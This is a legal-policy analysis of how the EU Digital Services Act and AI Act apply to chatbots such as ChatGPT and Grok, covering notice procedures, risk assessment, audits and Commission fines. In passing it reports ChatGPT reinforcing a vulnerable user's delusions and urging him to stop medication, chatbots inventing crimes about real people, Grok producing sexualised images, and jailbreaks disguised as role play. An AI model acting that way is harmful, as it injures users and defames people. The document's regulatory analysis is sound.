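Under Article 20, a user has at least six months to complain to the platform about its decision free of charge, and the platform may not leave the handling of the complaint entirely to automated tools. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, which normally has to decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body's decision is not binding, and the user can go to court at any stage.

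According to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact Transparency Report 2025*, a French trusted flagger sent 29,640 notifications to online platforms in 2025, which led to the removal of 28,800 pieces of content, or 97%. Under Article 22, platforms must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers. The removal rate is high, but it comes from platforms, where a post stays at the same address until someone takes it down.

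Few of these remedies apply to a private chat. A company may offer similar ones voluntarily, and OpenAI accepts email appeals from users whose content or accounts it has restricted. The surgeon, by contrast, wants the company to restrict something, and it has declined.

### Search engines that are not hosts

Articles 16 to 18 and 20 to 22 do not mention search engines. ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine therefore does not by itself require it to process the surgeon's notice. A service that was only a search engine would have to publish its terms and report back on official orders, but it could leave her notice unanswered without breaching Article 16.

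Lorente and Gardhouse's view that search engines are hosting services would close this gap. ChatGPT stores prompts and files, which leads to a similar result, but OpenAI could still argue that it hosts only those and not the answers.

The surgeon can reasonably reply that Article 16 covers "specific items of information" present on the service and, unlike Article 17, does not expressly require that a user provided them. An answer saved in the patient's chat history fits that description. However, the definition of hosting covers only information from users. The surgeon's reading seems better for a saved conversation, because the prompt and reply are stored together and make little sense apart, but the question remains open.

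In practice OpenAI does not insist on the distinction. Its form accepts reports about ChatGPT generally, and its 2025 report covers the chatbot itself as well as the search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. However, in its 2024 report OpenAI described the content it moderates under the DSA as material that users provide or publish and third-party material in search results, neither of which includes claims that the model makes up.

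### Finding the answer

Even if Article 16 applies, the surgeon has to identify what she wants removed. Shared conversations and custom GPTs have public links she can cite, but the patient's chat is visible only in his account, and she may have only a screenshot.

The DSA allows a notice to include additional information "adapted to the type of content and to the specific type of hosting service", so the prompt, the date and a screenshot might be enough. But the operator may not be able to find the chat without knowing whose account it is in, and searching every user's conversations for her name would intrude on their privacy. She also can't expect to see the same text if she tests the chatbot herself. A model's wording usually depends partly on chance, and the answer can also depend on the phrasing of the question, earlier messages and whatever the search tool returns. She may get a correct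 answer and conclude that the company has fixed the problem, when the chatbot may still repeat the accusation to other users.

Her complaint is about something the model tends to generate, but the procedure deals with items that already exist. Under Recital 51, action on a notice should be "strictly targeted" at the specific item, and a host that cannot remove it for technical or operational reasons should tell the person who reported it. A company could therefore comply with Article 16 by deleting the patient's chat or explaining why it cannot find it.

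A person who reports an illegal answer would probably need to go to court to prevent the service from repeating it. Article 6(4) preserves the power of national courts and authorities to require a host to "terminate or prevent" an infringement. Any such order must respect the ban on general monitoring in Article 8, if that ban covers generated text.

### Ways to stop an answer

An operator that wants to help has several options, none of them complete.

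| Response | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored chat | Further access to that copy | The same claim in other chats, and screenshots |
| Block a name or topic | Most answers that use the name | Misspellings and descriptions such as "the head of surgery at" a named hospital |
| Filter outputs | Recognisable kinds of content, such as sexual images | False statements that look like ordinary prose |
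| Correct or block a source | Answers based on that web page | Copies elsewhere, and claims from training or invented by the model |
| Retrain the model | Some of the tendency to make the claim | Unusual prompts, and products that still use the old version |

Deletion is the closest to the response the DSA was designed for, but it achieves the least and may destroy evidence that the surgeon needs in court.

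Blocking the doctor's name is quick and fairly effective, but it also stops the chatbot from giving patients correct information about her or another doctor with the same name. That is hard to reconcile with the "strictly targeted" action described in recital 51, although the recital is mainly about users' freedom of expression and information.

Filters work best when illegality is visible in the output. OpenAI scans uploaded images and videos for child sexual abuse material by comparing them with a database of known files and using software to detect likely new material. No comparable program can tell from a sentence alone whether a surgeon has lost her licence. It would have to check the medical register, and for many other accusations there is no official record to consult.

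Blocking a source makes sense if the search tool found the accusation on a website. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company and its outside search provider block illegal material by web address. OpenAI's reporting guide says that staff may apply filters to stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources that people have reported. Neither measure helps if the model produced the claim without searching, because there may be no document to correct.

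Retraining the model comes closest to addressing the cause, but it is slow and expensive for a single complaint, and the developer cannot be certain that the claim is gone without testing every way of asking for it. An operator that rents the model cannot retrain it.

Most of the measures OpenAI lists apply to users or to material with a fixed location. The company can restrict accounts, disable shared links, block search results and hide custom GPTs. It does not present the list as complete, but none of the listed measures changes the model's output for later users.

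A fix can also be too narrow when one model runs in several products. In January 2026 X faced a backlash because Grok was producing sexualised images of real people. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, wrote that by 14 January X had announced it would limit how the @grok account on the social network could edit images, but had announced no changes to the separate chatbot or to the underlying features that made such images possible.

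In the surgeon's case, the most sensible combination is probably to block any source that makes the accusation and add a narrow filter that catches her name near words such as "fraud" or "licence". The company would then have to test it with questions worded in many different ways. Article 16 does not clearly require any of this.

### The deepfake audit and the missing deadline

Sexualised deepfakes should be an easier case, because the images are often on websites with fixed addresses. But *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, found that the DSA gives the people depicted little protection.

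Between 26 and 30 September 2026, they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covertly taken images of women in public life. They used ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 sites, and downloaded no images. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six female members.

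The headline number covers very different situations, and one person can be in several groups:

| Finding | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual image online | 8 |
| Page with the member's biography or portrait next to a link to an AI "nudifier" app | 22 |
| Other active result under the member's name, such as a forum request | 11 |
| Search result still listed, but no content found | 37 |
| Search result still listed after authorities removed the website | 26 |

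The eight members with manipulated images online were all women. For some of the group of 37, the images may never have existed, because websites also use politicians' names to attract visitors. "One in six" therefore measures exposure to this kind of site, not confirmed images. The method could also miss a lot, since it relied on Google's index and a fixed list of websites.

The last row of the table shows that a search engine can keep listing removed material for months. Authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026, but almost four months later searches for ten members still returned results from it. This also affects chatbots with web search, because the index they rely on may still list a page after it has been removed. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically drop every result from a website once authorities have seized it.

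Shultz and colleagues also criticise the DSA for relying on victims to find and report images themselves, while its strongest duties apply only to the largest services. Most of the 200 websites are small, and many are registered or hosted outside the EU. The paper considers them subject only to Article 16. Even Article 16 may not cover the nudifier apps, because they generate the images themselves and, like chatbots, may not count as hosting services. Euronews reported in May 2026 that EU negotiators had agreed to ban such apps and give companies until 2 December to comply.

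The audit's most specific criticism is that neither the DSA nor the EU's data protection law sets a fixed deadline for removing such images. New rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours. Article 16 of the DSA requires only a "timely" decision. Recital 52 adds that companies can be expected to act without delay when a notice concerns a threat to someone's life or safety.

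A flexible standard is defensible for defamation, where a company may need time to check facts and a short deadline would encourage it to remove true statements. It is much harder to defend for sexual deepfakes, which spread quickly and are usually easy to recognise. A stated target also lets people who report content hold the company to it. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of ten business days for reviewing most reports, but OpenAI promises only to review notices in general "as quickly as possible".

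A 48-hour limit would help a politician who can point to a web page. It would help the surgeon less, because even if the company deleted the patient's chat the same day, the model could still repeat the accusation to someone else.

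## Risk assessment, mitigation and audit for the largest services

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA are more relevant to the surgeon's main problem, which is that a model may repeat its accusation. They require the largest services to identify and reduce risks arising from how those services work. The articles do not provide for a complaint form she could use, but if a chatbot regularly attributes invented crimes to real people, its operator would have to treat this as a risk to those people's rights and act on it.

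### The yearly cycle

The dates in the table assume that the Commission notified OpenAI on the day it announced ChatGPT's designation. The deadline would then fall at the end of December, the date also given in PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

| Step | What the company must do | Timing for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Assess (Article 34) | Identify and analyse systemic risks | By January 2027, then at least yearly and before certain launches |
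| Mitigate (Article 35) | Take measures that fit those risks | From January 2027 |
| Audit (Article 37) | Have an independent auditor check compliance | First report by about January 2028 |
| Give access to data (Article 40) | Supply data to regulators and qualifying researchers | On request from January 2027 |
| Publish (Article 42) | Release moderation reports, and later the risk assessment and audit | Moderation report by about March 2027, then every six months; the rest by about April 2028 |

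OpenAI must send its first risk assessment to the Commission and the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, without undue delay. The public may wait much longer, because the publication deadline runs from when the company receives the audit report. If the auditor takes the full year, an assessment from December 2026 could stay unpublished until spring 2028, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it describes. The company may also remove confidential or security-sensitive details from the public version.

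### Assessing the risks

Article 34 lists four groups of systemic risk:

- the dissemination of illegal content through the service;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The company has to consider how severe and how likely each harm is, and how its algorithms, moderation, terms, advertising and use of data contribute to it. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, it must also examine deliberate manipulation of the service and differences between regions and languages. A chatbot's safeguards, for example, may work better in English than in Maltese.

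Lorente and Gardhouse see risks from ChatGPT in all four groups. It can write instructions for fraud on request, and users can get round its safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts that disguise a forbidden request, for instance as role play. It gives one confident answer where a search engine shows several sources, so people may stop comparing sources. On mental health, they cite a New York Times investigation into a vulnerable user whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced. The chatbot encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and take more ketamine.

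These examples show that serious harm is possible, but not how common it is. Lorente and Gardhouse call ChatGPT's risks comparable to those of social networks and search engines, but they mostly compare kinds of harm. Article 34 also requires providers to consider how probable the harm is.

Article 34 may cover an unlawful claim that many users receive separately in private answers, because it refers to "dissemination" without adding "to the public". OpenAI might object that a private answer does not "disseminate" anything, but this would make little difference because the other three groups of risk do not depend on dissemination.

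### The chat function as a "related system"

The DSA does not define the "related systems" that a risk assessment must cover. If ChatGPT's designation covers only its search function, the meaning of that term determines whether the assessment must include conversations without a web search.

There are good reasons for the risk assessment to include replies that don't use search. An earlier reply can affect how ChatGPT interprets the web pages it finds later in the same conversation, and an assessment limited to search would cover only fragments of many conversations.

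The European Commission's rules for auditors, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), support the same conclusion. Recital 25 discusses how to check whether a company has reduced the risks of applications based on large language models, "such as chat functionalities". The Commission adopted the rules in October 2023, after Microsoft had added a chatbot to Bing, so it may have been thinking of assistants inside existing search engines. Even so, it evidently expected auditors to examine chat functions under Article 35.

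The concept should, however, be limited to systems that affect what users of the designated service see or do. For ChatGPT, this would include the chat function, its memory of earlier conversations and the software that selects advertisements, but not a bank's customer-service bot that runs on the same model. If sharing a model were enough, ChatGPT's risk assessment would have to cover every bank and retailer that rents the model from OpenAI. This limit is an interpretation and does not appear in the DSA.

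Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that, even if the chat function is not a related system, Article 34 allows scrutiny of how the model's training and design affect the information users receive, including which sources it selects, ranks and cites. They would include the effect on news publishers in that scrutiny, because media pluralism is among the fundamental rights listed in Article 34.

### Before a launch

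A company must also assess the risks before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on them. The DSA does not define a critical impact. For ChatGPT, a public feed of users' conversations or a new tool for editing photographs of real people would almost certainly qualify, but a redesigned menu would not.

Model updates are harder to classify. A new model can leave the interface unchanged but give different medical advice or be easier to jailbreak. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects risk assessment to be more dynamic for AI companies than for traditional platforms because AI products change so quickly, and notes that AI companies have little guidance.

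A major new model should probably count as a functionality, because otherwise the duty would not cover some of the most important changes an AI company makes. But a full assessment for every small update would be impractical. The Commission's audit rules require the auditor to check how the company identified launches that needed an assessment and whether it did so correctly. OpenAI would therefore be wise to record why it considered an update minor. The duty is also relevant to the Commission's investigation of X, which added Grok to a service that was already designated.

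OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, before the DSA's risk assessment duty applied to it. The DSA therefore did not require OpenAI to assess the advertising system before launch, but its first yearly assessment must cover that system.

### A hypothetical calculation

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT search has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Suppose each user receives ten answers a month, and one answer in a million is illegal.

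159,100,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,591

ChatGPT would then give about 1,600 illegal answers a month, or 19,000 a year. An individual user would wait more than 8,000 years, on average, to receive one. A company could make the problem look negligible by reporting only the rate, and a critic could greatly exaggerate the danger to any one person by quoting only the total.

The total also depends on how many people use the service. With OpenAI's newer figure of 185.6 million users, it rises to about 1,860 a month, even though the model is no worse.

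Severity and the number of readers also matter. If the 1,600 answers were false claims that restaurants had failed hygiene inspections, they could hurt some businesses, but if they were sexual images of children, even a rate of one in a million would be alarming. A private answer usually has one reader, so one illegal reply that a bot posts in public to 100,000 readers reaches far more people than all 1,600 private answers together.

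An average rate can also hide a higher rate in one part of the service. If 1,000 of the illegal answers were in a language that accounts for 1% of all answers, the rate in that language would be about 63 in a million.

#### Estimating the rate

If one answer in a million is illegal, testers who pick answers at random would have to read about a million to expect to find one. If they read 10,000 and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about three in 10,000, which is 300 times the actual rate. Under the "rule of three", the upper limit after *n* answers without a problem is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need to read about three million answers and find none that were illegal.

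Letting software search first is more practical. Suppose a filter flags 159,100 of the month's 1.59 billion answers as suspicious. Reviewers read a random sample of 2,000 flagged answers and find that 16, or 0.8%, are illegal, which implies about 1,273 illegal answers among those flagged. Testers then give the filter 100 known illegal answers, and it catches 80. If it also catches 80% of illegal answers in real use, the month's total number of illegal answers is 1,273 ÷ 0.8, or about 1,591.

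Because reviewers found only 16 illegal answers, chance alone gives this estimate a range of about 900 to 2,600. The 80% figure is even less certain, since users may receive illegal answers, such as false accusations, that are harder to recognise than the test examples. Reviewers also have to know which country's law applies.

Testers can also attack the chatbot with jailbreaks. This shows how easily its safeguards fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. If 5% of hostile prompts succeed, the number of failures each month still depends on how many hostile prompts people write.

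The Commission's audit rules require representative samples that take account of changes to the service, personalisation and, where appropriate, groups such as minors. The auditor must justify the sample size. Neither these rules nor the DSA sets an acceptable rate of illegal answers.

### Reducing the risks

Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures that fit the specific risks the company has found. It lists eleven kinds of measure, including changes to a service's design, tests of its algorithms, faster handling of reports, and age checks. A company does not have to adopt all of them.

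The provider must give particular consideration to fundamental rights when it chooses mitigation measures. If ChatGPT refused every question about a named person, it would make fewer false accusations, but nobody could use it to learn about a government minister. A narrower measure would require the model to search the web and cite a source before accusing anyone of a crime. OpenAI could then test whether false accusations became less common. Unlike deleting one person's chat, this measure could also protect people who have never complained.

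### What the Commission considers inadequate

Two sets of preliminary findings from late 2026 show what the Commission expects of risk assessments and safeguards. The companies can still contest the findings.

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published by the European Commission on 6 November 2026, concerns "rabbit holes". The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. They analysed about 20,000 of them with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design.

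TikTok had identified some of these dangers itself, but the Commission concluded that the company had not analysed them properly and that its safeguards did not work. The "dispersion" technique, meant to vary the feed, was ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) had similarly criticised TikTok's assessment of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

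Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok's risk report gave a single set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", so it is hard to tell how seriously TikTok took rabbit holes. TikTok rated the category medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards. The evidence for the lower rating included removals of videos about suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves online, so the number of removals is no evidence that dispersion works. Isola also criticises TikTok for measuring how many people use its tools instead of what effect the tools have.

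In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission reports that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram generated billions of impressions in the EU. It preliminarily found that Meta had not sufficiently assessed tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. It also found that Meta had not taken adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, or given users adequate tools to report them.

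Meta had known about the risk, which stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, train its reviewers better and exchange warning signs with banks, among other measures.

A poor assessment can also lead to a fine. PPC Land reports that the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

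For OpenAI, the TikTok findings are probably the more important of the two. A chatbot can also do harm through a long series of lawful replies, for instance by repeatedly agreeing with a depressed user, and testing replies one by one would miss this. OpenAI would need to test long conversations and measure whether a safeguard, such as a suggestion to contact a doctor, changes what happens next. The comparison is imperfect because TikTok selects the next video, whereas a chatbot's user writes the next prompt.

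### The audit

The company chooses and pays its own auditor. Article 37 protects the auditor's independence by barring firms that sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and by prohibiting fees that depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data, staff, premises and test systems.

The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. If the overall opinion is anything other than "positive", the company has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

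An auditor of ChatGPT would first examine OpenAI's internal controls. If they looked weak, the auditor would have to test the system itself, for example in a simulated environment or with adversarial prompts. The auditor would also have to compare how OpenAI dealt with each risk before and after a safeguard was in place.

One weakness is that auditors base their criteria on benchmarks the company supplies. If OpenAI set a lenient target and met it, the auditor could criticise the target and still conclude "positive with comments". Regular audits also do not guarantee improvement. Meta was subject to them during the years when, according to the Commission, it failed to control scam advertisements.

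### Advertisements and access for researchers

Slaughter and May counted 31 European countries in which ChatGPT had begun to show advertisements by the time of its designation. Article 39 requires OpenAI to publish a searchable register of those shown in the EU. For each advertisement, the register must contain:

- the content, the advertiser and whoever paid, if that is someone else;
- the period in which it ran;
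- any groups it was aimed at and the main criteria for selecting them;
- the total number of people it reached and, for targeted groups, figures by member state where applicable.

Entries stay in the register for a year after the advertisement last appeared, and they must not contain personal data about the people who saw it.

According to PPC Land, OpenAI at first selected advertisements by conversation topic, general location and type of device. It is unclear how much of this the register must show, because Article 39 refers to targeting "particular groups of recipients", and people discussing weight loss may not count as a group. The register would not contain the conversation itself or products that the model recommended without payment. If OpenAI removes an advertisement as illegal, the register must give the reasons but omit the content and the advertiser, which makes the register less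 useful for studying scams.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data. Under the more powerful one, the Irish coordinator can approve ("vet") researchers who belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The coordinator then sends OpenAI a request for the data. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

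The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Researchers could request data on how often ChatGPT refuses questions about self-harm in each language, or OpenAI's test results before and after a model update. A random sample of conversations would best check an estimate like the one above, but it would also be the hardest data to obtain, because people often reveal who they are even when they do not give their name. OpenAI could reduce this privacy risk by letting researchers analyse the conversations on its own systems and take away only totals.

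Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using this procedure to study whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. But access can be difficult. According to PPC Land, Germany's coordinator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six of them.

Researchers who have not been vetted, including those at non-profit groups, can also get access, but only to data that is publicly accessible on the service. On a social network, this includes millions of posts. On ChatGPT, it would include the directory of custom GPTs but not private chats.

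### The AI Act's separate risk assessment

The AI Act has its own systemic-risk rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. OpenAI has duties under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act because it develops such models and operates ChatGPT.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | A designated service and its related systems | A model with very advanced capabilities |
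| Who is responsible | The operator | The model developer |
| What triggers the duties | Designation, at 45 million monthly EU users or more | High-impact capabilities, presumed if training used more than 10²⁵ operations |
| When | Yearly and before critical launches | Throughout the model's life |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly independent audit; supervision by the Commission | Supervision by the Commission's AI Office; no yearly audit under the Act |

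The AI Act requires developers of these models to test them (including with adversarial prompts), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

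Bassini and Palumbo argue on Verfassungsblog that neither assessment can replace the other, because some dangers arise only in the finished product. However, the AI Act takes some account of finished products, since its definition of systemic risk covers harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". Developers therefore have to anticipate some of what other companies will do with their models.

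Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk rules apply to a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine. The corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model.

OpenAI could rely on a sound DSA assessment of ChatGPT to show that it had met some of its duties under the AI Act. It could also use its model tests as evidence in a DSA assessment, but the recital does not create a presumption that those tests satisfy Article 34.

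Even in that direction, the presumption is limited. The EU's code of practice for model developers requires signatories to consider whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and a risk assessment for a search engine might not address either danger. An assessment of ChatGPT also provides little information about products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The presumption appears in a recital, so it cannot override the duties in the AI Act's articles.

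Recital 119 of the AI Act concerns the classification of chatbots. Recital 120 links the Act's labelling rules to the DSA's duty to reduce the risks of synthetic content, especially for elections. Neither recital creates a presumption that a service complying with one Act also complies with the other.

### Labels for synthetic content

Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one mitigation measure. The labels would apply to generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The service would also give users an easy way to indicate such material. Since this is a measure that the largest services "may" take, they do not have to label deepfakes in every case, but they would need a good reason not to if deepfakes were a serious risk on their service.

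Article 50 of the AI Act imposes firmer duties, which mostly apply earlier, when someone creates or publishes the material. Providers of generative AI systems must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to produce a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Professional users must also disclose that text is AI-generated if it is published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

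The two laws can work together. OpenAI can place an invisible mark in an image that ChatGPT generates. If a user posts the image on Instagram, Meta's software can detect the mark and add a visible label. This fails if a screenshot or an edit removes the mark.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, but the agreement EU negotiators reached in May 2026 appears to have brought the deadline forward to 2 December 2026. Either way, the duty to mark ChatGPT's output begins within about a month of OpenAI's DSA deadline.

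A label does not make illegal content legal, so a sexual deepfake of a real person can still be a crime even if it is clearly marked as artificial. Labels would also do little for the surgeon, because the DSA measure does not cover text, and the mark that the AI Act requires on generated text may disappear when someone retypes or rewrites the accusation.

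## How the Commission investigates and fines, and the Grok case

If the Commission finds OpenAI's first risk assessment inadequate, it must gather evidence, open formal proceedings, set out its objections and give OpenAI a chance to answer them before it can fine the company. The first case to end in a fine, against X, took almost two years from the opening of proceedings. The Commission's investigation of Grok, the chatbot built into X, has lasted ten months so far.

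### The Commission and the Irish coordinator

X and OpenAI answer to the Irish coordinator and the Commission. Article 56 divides supervision between them according to the size of the service and the duty in question.

| Suspected breach | Irish coordinator | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| A small hosting service based in Ireland ignores reports of illegal content | Investigates and fines | Has no power to fine |
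| A very large service ignores such reports | Can act unless the Commission has opened proceedings on the same breach | Can open proceedings |
| A very large service leaves a serious risk out of its assessment | Assists, and can ask the Commission to look into it | Investigates and fines |

According to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*, the Irish coordinator can agree commitments with a company, tell it to end a breach and order interim measures against serious harm. Article 52 requires member states to set the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which is also the Commission's limit, so small companies risk as much as large ones in proportion to their turnover.

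Once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities lose the power to enforce the DSA against the same suspected breach. Prosecutors and courts can still apply other laws. PPC Land reports that the Irish coordinator helped prepare the Grok investigation and remains associated with it.

The surgeon could complain to her country's coordinator about how a chatbot company handled her report. But she cannot force the Commission to open a case, and any fine would go to the EU rather than to her.

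### From first questions to a decision

The Commission usually starts by requesting information under Article 67. A company may leave a simple request unanswered, but it risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must reply. The Commission can also interview people who agree to talk (Article 68) and inspect offices, where its officials may copy records and ask for explanations of an algorithm (Article 69). It can also order access to databases and algorithms (Article 72). In a chatbot case, the most useful evidence would probably be the system instructions, the filter settings and the results of any tests before launch.

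The Commission can do most of this before it opens formal proceedings under Article 66. Opening them means only that it suspects a breach. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing them.

During proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures under Article 70 if the matter is urgent because users could suffer serious damage. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The order must be temporary, but the Commission can renew it. Interim measures are the Commission's fastest way of dealing with a dangerous feature because it does not have to complete the investigation first.

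A company can also offer commitments, which become binding and end the case without a fine if the Commission accepts them under Article 71. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the facts change materially. TikTok offered commitments after the Commission criticised its advertising register in May 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, they include showing the full content of each advertisement and updating the register more quickly. X did not settle, and the Commission fined it €35 million for breaking the same rules on advertising registers.

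If there is no settlement, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can then examine the investigation file and reply in writing. The Commission gave Meta this opportunity over scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of the national coordinators.

Under Article 73, the Commission then either closes the case or finds a breach and orders the company to end it, usually with a fine. If the company breached one of the special duties of the largest services, Article 75 also requires it to draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of how it carries out the plan. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. If X went to court, it had to pay its fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee.

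### The maximum penalties

The DSA sets its penalties as percentages of turnover. The last column shows the amounts for a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year.

| Conduct | Ceiling | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a DSA duty, an interim order or a binding commitment | 6% of annual turnover | €1.2 billion |
| Giving false or misleading information, or refusing an inspection | 1% of annual turnover | €200 million |
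| Failing to comply with a decision on time | 5% of average daily turnover, for each day | About €2.7 million a day |

For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the daily payment is €20 billion ÷ 365 × 5%, or about €2.7 million. If the company failed to comply for a year, it would owe €1 billion in daily payments, on top of any fine for the original breach.

Article 76 limits the payments to 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. This is badly worded, because it could be read as 5% of a whole year's turnover every day, which for this company would be €1 billion a day. Article 52, which sets the limit for national authorities, refers to average *daily* turnover, and this is the only sensible reading of Article 76 too.

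Two positions the Commission took when it fined X make the ceilings higher than they first appear. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) applies the 6% limit to each breach separately, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €3.6 billion for three breaches. The Commission also counts the turnover of the whole "undertaking", a competition-law term for all the businesses under common control.

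X argued that only its Irish subsidiary's turnover should count towards the maximum fine, which is 6% of turnover. The Commission instead used the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk". It did not calculate 6% of that unit's turnover, because X supplied figures only for one parent company, X Holdings. The fines were below 6% of X Holdings' turnover alone, so the Commission did not need the full figure.

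### The €120 million fine on X

The fine of December 2025 was the first under the DSA, and it had nothing to do with Grok. It covered three breaches:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts X had verified (Article 25) | €45 million |
| An advertising register that was hard to search and unreliable (Article 39) | €35 million |
| Obstacles for researchers who wanted public data (Article 40(12)) | €40 million |

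The Commission sent its first formal request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. The final decision came almost 17 months later.

X said the articles were vague, the Commission had given no guidance and there were no earlier cases to follow. The Commission replied that companies have to study a new law and comply from the day it applies to them. Otherwise, every new duty would in practice start late. The Commission still treated the DSA's novelty as a mitigating factor and reduced the fines.

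A chatbot company could make X's argument with more justification. For example, it might honestly misjudge whether its chat function is a "related system". Under the Commission's reasoning, this uncertainty could reduce a fine but would not rule one out.

The size of such a fine is hard to predict. The Commission borrowed its method from competition cases and considered how serious the breaches were, how long they lasted (at least 27 months) and how many people used X. It also wanted the sum to deter other companies. But it published no formula for turning these factors into an amount, and the version of the decision that the US House Judiciary Committee released blacks out X Holdings' turnover and the percentage that each fine represents.

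The decision is addressed to X Holdings, X.AI Holdings, X's Irish company and Musk personally, and the Commission can demand the whole fine from any of them. X.AI Holdings is the parent of xAI, which develops Grok. So before it opened the Grok case, the Commission had already treated the chatbot's developer as part of the group that provides X.

#### The action plan

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting two of the three breaches. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised a faster advertising register with better search, free data for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid those researchers to collect public posts automatically. The plan does not cover Grok. It also does not cover the checkmarks, because Article 75 applies only to the special duties of the largest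 services.

In June, the Board of national coordinators called the proposed changes "partially adequate" but considered the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission clarified several points for X and then accepted the plan. X has six months to carry it out, until about mid-January 2027, and must then submit an audit.

### The Grok investigation

xAI launched Grok in November 2023, and X has built it into the social network in various ways since 2024. Users can ask it to write text, make images or explain other people's posts. In mid-2025 the @grok account produced antisemitic content, and on 19 September the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about it.

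A more serious problem arose at the end of the year. PPC Land reports that on 25 December users documented that Grok could produce prohibited images of minors. A few days later, X introduced a feature that let people edit photographs on the site with one click. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes how requests such as "put her in a bikini" were enough to alter a picture of a real person. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced further restrictions five days later.

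The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. In the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said that the risks "seem to have materialised" and had exposed people in the EU to serious harm. It is investigating whether X:

- assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being;
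- carried out a separate risk assessment before it introduced Grok's functions, and sent the report to the Commission.

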